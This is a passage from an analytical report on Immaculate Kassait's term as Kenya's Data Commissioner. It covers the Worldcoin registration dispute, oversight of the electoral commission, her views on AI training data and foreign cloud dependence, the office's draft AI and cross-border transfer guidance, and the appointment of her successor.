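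She also argued that registering a company was different from licensing it. "We don't register them to do their core business," she said, and compared Worldcoin to phone companies, which register with her office but get their licences from the Communications Authority. The committee's chairman, John Kiarie, was not satisfied. He asked whether she had sought help from the police to enforce her letter, and told her to submit her answers again.

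Kassait was right that registration is neither a licence nor a finding that a company obeys the Act. But she went too far when she told MPs that her office's duty ended once it issued the certificate. The office can investigate on its own initiative, and in its 2025 award entry it gave Worldcoin as an example of such an investigation. Iris scans are also sensitive data, so an application to collect them on a large scale was a good reason to look more closely. Kiarie's question about enforcement was the most damaging. If the letter came before the queues, as the MPs assumed, the office ordered the company to stop and then did not check that it had.

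The Katiba Institute and four others took Tools for Humanity to court in 2023. On 5 May 2025 the High Court ordered the company to delete, under the ODPC's supervision, the biometric data that Worldcoin had collected unlawfully. Wakoba reported that in January 2026 the office confirmed the deletion, which its own audit had verified. The process took more than two years, but losing the scans it had paid for was probably worse for the company than a fine of at most five million shillings.

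### Supervising the IEBC

The organisations Kassait now supervised included her old employer, the electoral commission (IEBC). When Parliament passed the Data Protection Act, it also amended the law governing the commission to apply the data protection principles to voters' data. According to ODPC's *Guidance Notes for Electoral Purposes*, the IEBC must keep the register of voters accurate and secure. When it collects people's data, it must tell them why it needs the data and who else will receive it. Because fingerprints are sensitive data, it must also carry out an impact assessment and adopt stronger safeguards.

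The guidance is less convincing on consent. It treats maintaining the register as a public task, which needs no consent, but requires the IEBC to obtain consent when it first collects a voter's details, on the ground that registration is voluntary. Elsewhere it says that consent is valid only if a person can refuse without suffering for it. But someone who refuses to give the IEBC the required details may lose the chance to vote, so the choice is not really free.

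In October 2025 Kassait gave evidence on election data to the parliamentary committee that oversees the implementation of the Constitution. She said neither the IEBC nor any other electoral body had notified her office of a data breach, Mount Kenya Times reported. Her office had audited the Registrar of Political Parties but had yet to audit the IEBC. It was also still reviewing the IEBC's application to register as a data handler, almost five years after she took office.

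Her statement shows only that her office had received no report of a breach. An organisation may fail to notice a breach or decide not to report it. Other organisations did report breaches, and the office reviewed 81 in 2024–25. An audit could have checked for a breach at the IEBC by examining who had access to the register and whether anyone had copied or altered it. The audit was overdue, since the press had reported at least ten security loopholes in the same register in 2017. Kassait's decade at the commission made an independent check even more important, because without one the public had to rely on a former IEBC director's account of what the IEBC had told her.

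## What did Kassait say about AI and control of data, and how did the term end?

Kassait gave her fullest account of artificial intelligence (AI) in an exit interview published on 10 November 2026, days before her term ended. She asked whether organisations tell people that their data will be reused to train AI systems, and she argued that Kenya negotiates from a weak position because it depends on foreign technology. Her office had circulated a far more detailed guidance note on AI in July, but there is no sign that it finished the note before she left. Parliament approved her successor only after her term had ended.

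### Reusing personal data to train AI

In the interview, Kassait discussed organisations that collect personal details and later feed them into AI tools to develop products. "Did they tell the data subject that the data will be repurposed?" she asked, according to allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026). A data subject is the person the data describes. She said accountability becomes harder to establish as the data moves between controllers, processors and AI platforms.

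Her question rests on the principle of purpose limitation. An organisation that collects data for one purpose may not use it for another, incompatible purpose without a new legal basis. Under ODPC's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the organisation must judge compatibility by considering the kind of data, what people could reasonably have expected when they provided it, and how the new use could affect them.

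The office considers the case of a public hospital that keeps patient records to treat people. A company asks for the records to train a diagnostic tool, which it plans to license commercially. The records contain health data, which is sensitive, and patients gave it for their own care. The office concludes that building a commercial product is incompatible with that purpose, so the hospital cannot hand over the records without further assessment and legal authority.

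Kassait's question would identify organisations that reuse data in secret, but one that had told the patients would still need a lawful reason for the reuse. The office points out in the same note that a privacy notice does not amount to consent.

She had spoken about AI in more general terms earlier in the year. In a conference address that ODPC (2026) reported in its February bulletin, she named AI, cloud computing and data-driven public services as technologies that "are transforming how we live and work". She proposed public awareness, training and cooperation, which place few obligations on anyone.

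### The draft guidance note on AI

The July 2026 note explains how the Data Protection Act applies to any public or private body that builds, buys or uses AI systems involving the personal data of people in Kenya. It has no foreword by Kassait, so its wording is the office's rather than her own.

The office defines five roles. An AI developer designs, trains or substantially modifies a system, and an AI provider makes one available to others. A foundation model provider supplies a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. An AI deployer uses a system in its operations, and an AI user is a person who operates it under the deployer's authority. The Act's division between controllers and processors still applies alongside these roles. A bank that buys a fraud detection service is a deployer, and its vendor is a processor if it handles customers' data only on the bank's instructions.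 If the vendor decides to use the same data to improve its own product, it becomes a controller with its own duties, because it is now determining the purpose for which the data is used. Kassait described this kind of blurred accountability in November.

The note then follows a system through seven stages.

| Stage | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Design | Define the purpose and legal basis; consider whether the system can work without personal data |
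| Data collection | Check where training data came from and whether its use is lawful |
| Training | Secure the data, test for bias, and delete or anonymise the data afterwards |
| Testing | Complete the impact assessment; test accuracy, explanations and human review |
| Deployment | Update privacy notices, registration and contracts; check transfers abroad |
| Operation | Monitor accuracy and bias, audit the system, and record incidents |
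| Retirement | Delete the data and check whether anyone could recover it from the model |

The last stage is difficult because a trained model can retain personal details in its parameters, the numerical values learned from the data. If an organisation cannot remove those details, the office asks it to document why and take other measures to reduce the harm. A person who asks for deletion may therefore get only part of what the Act provides for.

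Impact assessments are compulsory for eight of the twelve uses the office lists as examples: credit scoring, health diagnostics, facial recognition of customers, content recommendations on consumer platforms, student assessment, recruitment, payment fraud detection and employee productivity monitoring. A chatbot that takes no personal data, an internal spam filter and a translation tool that works on anonymised text also need an assessment unless the organisation documents that the risk is low. Only industrial maintenance software that processes no personal data is exempt.

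PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, pointed out that the draft includes recommendation systems, which puts ordinary personalised content in the same group as facial recognition. The draft also lists chatbots, and the ODPC itself runs one to answer the public's questions. ODPC's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) presented it as an ethical use of AI that freed staff for more complex work. By the draft's reasoning, even a chatbot that asks for no personal data needs a closer look, because people may type in private details anyway.

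The office also holds that finding personal data publicly online does not by itself make it lawful to train AI on it. A firm that wants to train a language model on social media posts must first ask whether people published them in a way that permits this use, which legal basis applies, and whether anonymised or artificial text would do instead. This does not ban collecting data from the internet, and a company could still argue that it has a legitimate interest in the data, but it would have to write down why that interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned.

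The draft builds on people's existing right under the Act to refuse to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them. If an insurer's system rejects a claim as probable fraud, the insurer must disclose that a machine made the decision, explain the main factors, and have a qualified person review the claim from scratch.

The draft guidance note seems to add a requirement to the law in one place, which guidance cannot do. Under the Act, organisations "may" appoint a data protection officer, an internal adviser on compliance. The office repeats this and calls the appointment advisable, but its table of high-risk uses makes an officer mandatory for health diagnostics and biometric recognition. PPC Land noticed the same conflict. An organisation that declined to appoint an officer could fairly argue that the Act makes the appointment optional.

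Reaching foreign companies would be harder still. In Mwanaspoti's *New data guidelines good for consumer protection*, the managing partner of a public affairs consultancy welcomed the note but doubted that the office could enforce it against firms with no presence in Kenya. Ride-hailing drivers and restaurants depend on models that companies build and run abroad. The Act covers such companies, but the office may not be able to inspect them or collect a fine. Worldcoin was easier to reach because it scanned people's irises in Nairobi.

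### Was the AI note made final?

The July text probably did not take effect before Kassait left. PPC Land described it as a draft with no commencement date, and its contents page still has a software error message where the foreword's page number should be. The office consulted on a companion note about emerging technologies from 1 to 17 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

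Kassait nevertheless said in November that the office had issued guidance on AI that set out acceptable uses, responsibilities and practices to avoid. This is accurate if "issued" means published, but it would mislead organisations that took it to mean the consultation had ended and the wording was final. The Act's rules on consent, purpose and automated decisions bind organisations either way.

### The AI Bill and the questions Kassait left aside

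Parliament may give much of this work to another regulator. The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would create an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner and place extra duties on high-risk systems, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). Ngugi (2026), writing in April while the Senate was taking public comments, objected to the Bill's three-body structure and to criminal penalties for failing to meet requirements he considered impossible. The ICT ministry's separate consultation on a national AI policy closed on 4 August.

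Kassait said in the interview that more comprehensive regulation might come after her office's guidance. Neither press account of the interview reports any view from her on the Bill or on a separate AI commissioner. The omission matters because the new office would overlap with the one she had spent six years building. For example, a lender's credit-scoring model could fall under both offices, as a high-risk AI system and as a use of personal data.

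Her reported remarks on AI deal mainly with how personal data gets into the systems: whether people know, whether organisations collect too much, and who is accountable as the data changes hands. In these accounts she says much less about what the systems produce, and nothing about biased scores, automated refusals, false statements about real people or deleting data from a trained model, although her office's draft covers all four. The accounts also don't mention police use of AI, for which the draft would require specific legal authority and independent oversight.

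### Foreign cloud services and Kenya's bargaining position

When the interviewer asked whether Kenya had enough control over data that foreign companies hold, Kassait answered, "It's a yes and no." She pointed to policies the country had adopted, including one on cloud computing, in which organisations rent storage and computing power from a provider. But Kenya still buys other countries' technology. Kenyans are "always playing catch-up", she said, and negotiations with multinationals are "lopsided" when a country has no platform or cloud of its own.

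The argument is persuasive about bargaining. A government that cannot move its data elsewhere has little leverage over its provider, and one that lacks technical expertise may not know which terms to demand. Kassait mentioned both weaknesses. But local data centres would fix only part of the problem if foreign companies ran them. The ODPC has already had to consider such arrangements. ODPC (2026) reported that the American company Oracle visited to discuss how its cloud region, a group of data centres serving one area, would comply with Kenyan data protection rules.

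Kassait said that data flows could not be stopped and that the priority was to protect the information through proper safeguards, Capital FM reported. She did not propose keeping all data inside the country. She wanted developers to build those safeguards into products from the start and to collect only the data that a stated purpose requires, a practice called data minimisation. She gave people's contacts and health data as examples of what apps should not routinely take. The office's AI draft treats it as a breach of the same rule when a digital lender gathers contact lists and social media activity to score borrowers.

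She also suggested digital public infrastructure, shared systems that would support public services with centrally managed and anonymised information. This might reduce the commercial trade in personal details, but it carries a risk of re-identification, which her own office raises in the AI draft. Linking supposedly anonymous data with other records can often reveal whose it is, and a central store would give an intruder more data to link.

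### The 2026 guidance on transfers abroad

The office addressed foreign processing more directly in its *Guidance Note on Cross Border Data Transfer* (2026). Owuor (2026), in *Data Commissioner tightens rules on cross-border data transfers amid rising cyber threats*, reported on 16 April that the guidance was already in place, but it was still a draft then. ODPC's *Draft Guidance Notes* invited comments until 15 May. The office seems to have finished this note since. *Kenya’s ODPC Issues 2026 Cross-Border Transfer Guidance*, by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, describes a published version with standard contract clauses.

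The Act allows an organisation to send personal data to a country with adequate protection, or to one without it if the organisation uses safeguards such as binding contract terms. According to Captain Compliance, the office counts giving someone abroad access to data as a transfer. So a hospital that stores its records on a server in Nairobi is transferring data if the provider's engineers can open them from another country.

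ITWeb's *Kenya tightens cross border data transfer rules* quoted Kassait describing the note as practical help with "the conditions for lawful cross-border transfers". The note is useful for that purpose, but it places much of the burden on the party with less bargaining power. A Kenyan bank that uses an overseas fraud detection service must assess the foreign country's protection and secure a suitable contract. If the vendor offers the same terms to every customer, the bank can only accept them or go without the service. Standard clauses give the bank a text to insist on, but the vendor can still refuse to sign. Mwanaspoti's *Regulator now plans tighter data shields on offshore AI platforms* reported that a separate draft proposal aimed to hold offshore AI providers themselves to account.

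Kassait listed two unfinished legal tasks. The first was ratifying the Malabo Convention, a 2014 African Union treaty on cybersecurity, electronic transactions and personal data. The second was reforming Kenyan law so that the office could pursue cross-border cases through mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally helps another obtain evidence. The convention could help with companies based in other African countries that have joined it, but it would do little about the large American cloud and AI companies. The reform of mutual assistance therefore looks more relevant to her complaint about multinationals, provided that their home governments cooperate.

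### International appearances and the rank of Senior Counsel

Kassait's office took part in two associations of regulators, the Network of African Data Protection Authorities and the Global Privacy Assembly, according to the March bulletin from ODPC (2026). At the ID4Africa forum in Addis Ababa, she joined a roundtable of African regulators and urged governments to apply data minimisation and purpose limitation to digital identity systems, including in emergencies. ODPC's *Data Commissioner Advocates for Trusted Digital ID Systems at ID4Africa Forum* gives the date as 23 May without a year, but it omits her later title of Senior Counsel, which suggests 2025 or earlier. On 10 March 2026, she addressed journalists at the second East Africa Data Governance Conference in Nairobi.

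Kassait became a Senior Counsel, a rank for distinguished advocates, in December 2025. Nairobi Leo quoted President William Ruto's order of 10 December, and allAfrica's *President Ruto Elevates 54 Advocates to Senior Counsel, Urges Integrity and Mentorship* (2025) covered the State House ceremony. ODPC's *Celebrating Data Commissioner Immaculate Kassait, SC, MBS* quotes a speech in which Ruto said the rules demanded sustained excellence in active practice and distinguished advocacy before the superior courts. Those criteria fit a courtroom lawyer better than someone who had run public offices for about fifteen years. The office's tribute praised her work as Data Commissioner and cited no court cases.

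### The succession

Capital FM reported on 26 August 2026 that the Public Service Commission (PSC) had begun looking for a successor to Kassait. The PSC received 152 applications, 26 more than in the round that selected her, and shortlisted 13 people, according to Capital FM's *MCK boss among 13 shortlisted for Data Commissioner role* (2026). One was David Omwoyo, chief executive of the Media Council of Kenya. The PSC held interviews on 5 October.

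President Ruto nominated Lydia Chelagat Sitienei on 9 November. Capital FM reported that she had been corporation secretary and director of legal services at the Communications Authority of Kenya, which licenses phone companies. So she knows an industry that holds a great deal of personal data. But like Kassait with the electoral commission, she may one day have to investigate her former employer.

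As a nominee, she promised tougher enforcement and wide public awareness campaigns, Kihaki reported in *Data Commissioner nominee pledges tougher privacy enforcement, proposes camera-free church zones*. The proposal for camera-free church zones was part of a wider concern with unauthorised filming and broadcasting. Kassait said her successor should be free to set her own priorities. Kassait planned to study cybersecurity and data governance further and to write an autobiography about setting up the office, which she hoped to publish by the end of January.

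Parliament's approval, reported on 2 December, came too late for a direct handover. Kassait's six-year term, counted from the oath, had ended in mid-November, about a week after the nomination. The gap was avoidable, because the end date had been known since 2020. The PSC's search became public less than twelve weeks before that date, although the second round in 2020 had taken more than eleven weeks from advertisement to parliamentary vote.

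Capital FM said the approval cleared the way for Sitienei to take office, so she had apparently not yet been sworn in. It gave no date for the swearing-in and named no acting head of the office, so it is unclear who had exercised the Data Commissioner's powers since Kassait's term ended.
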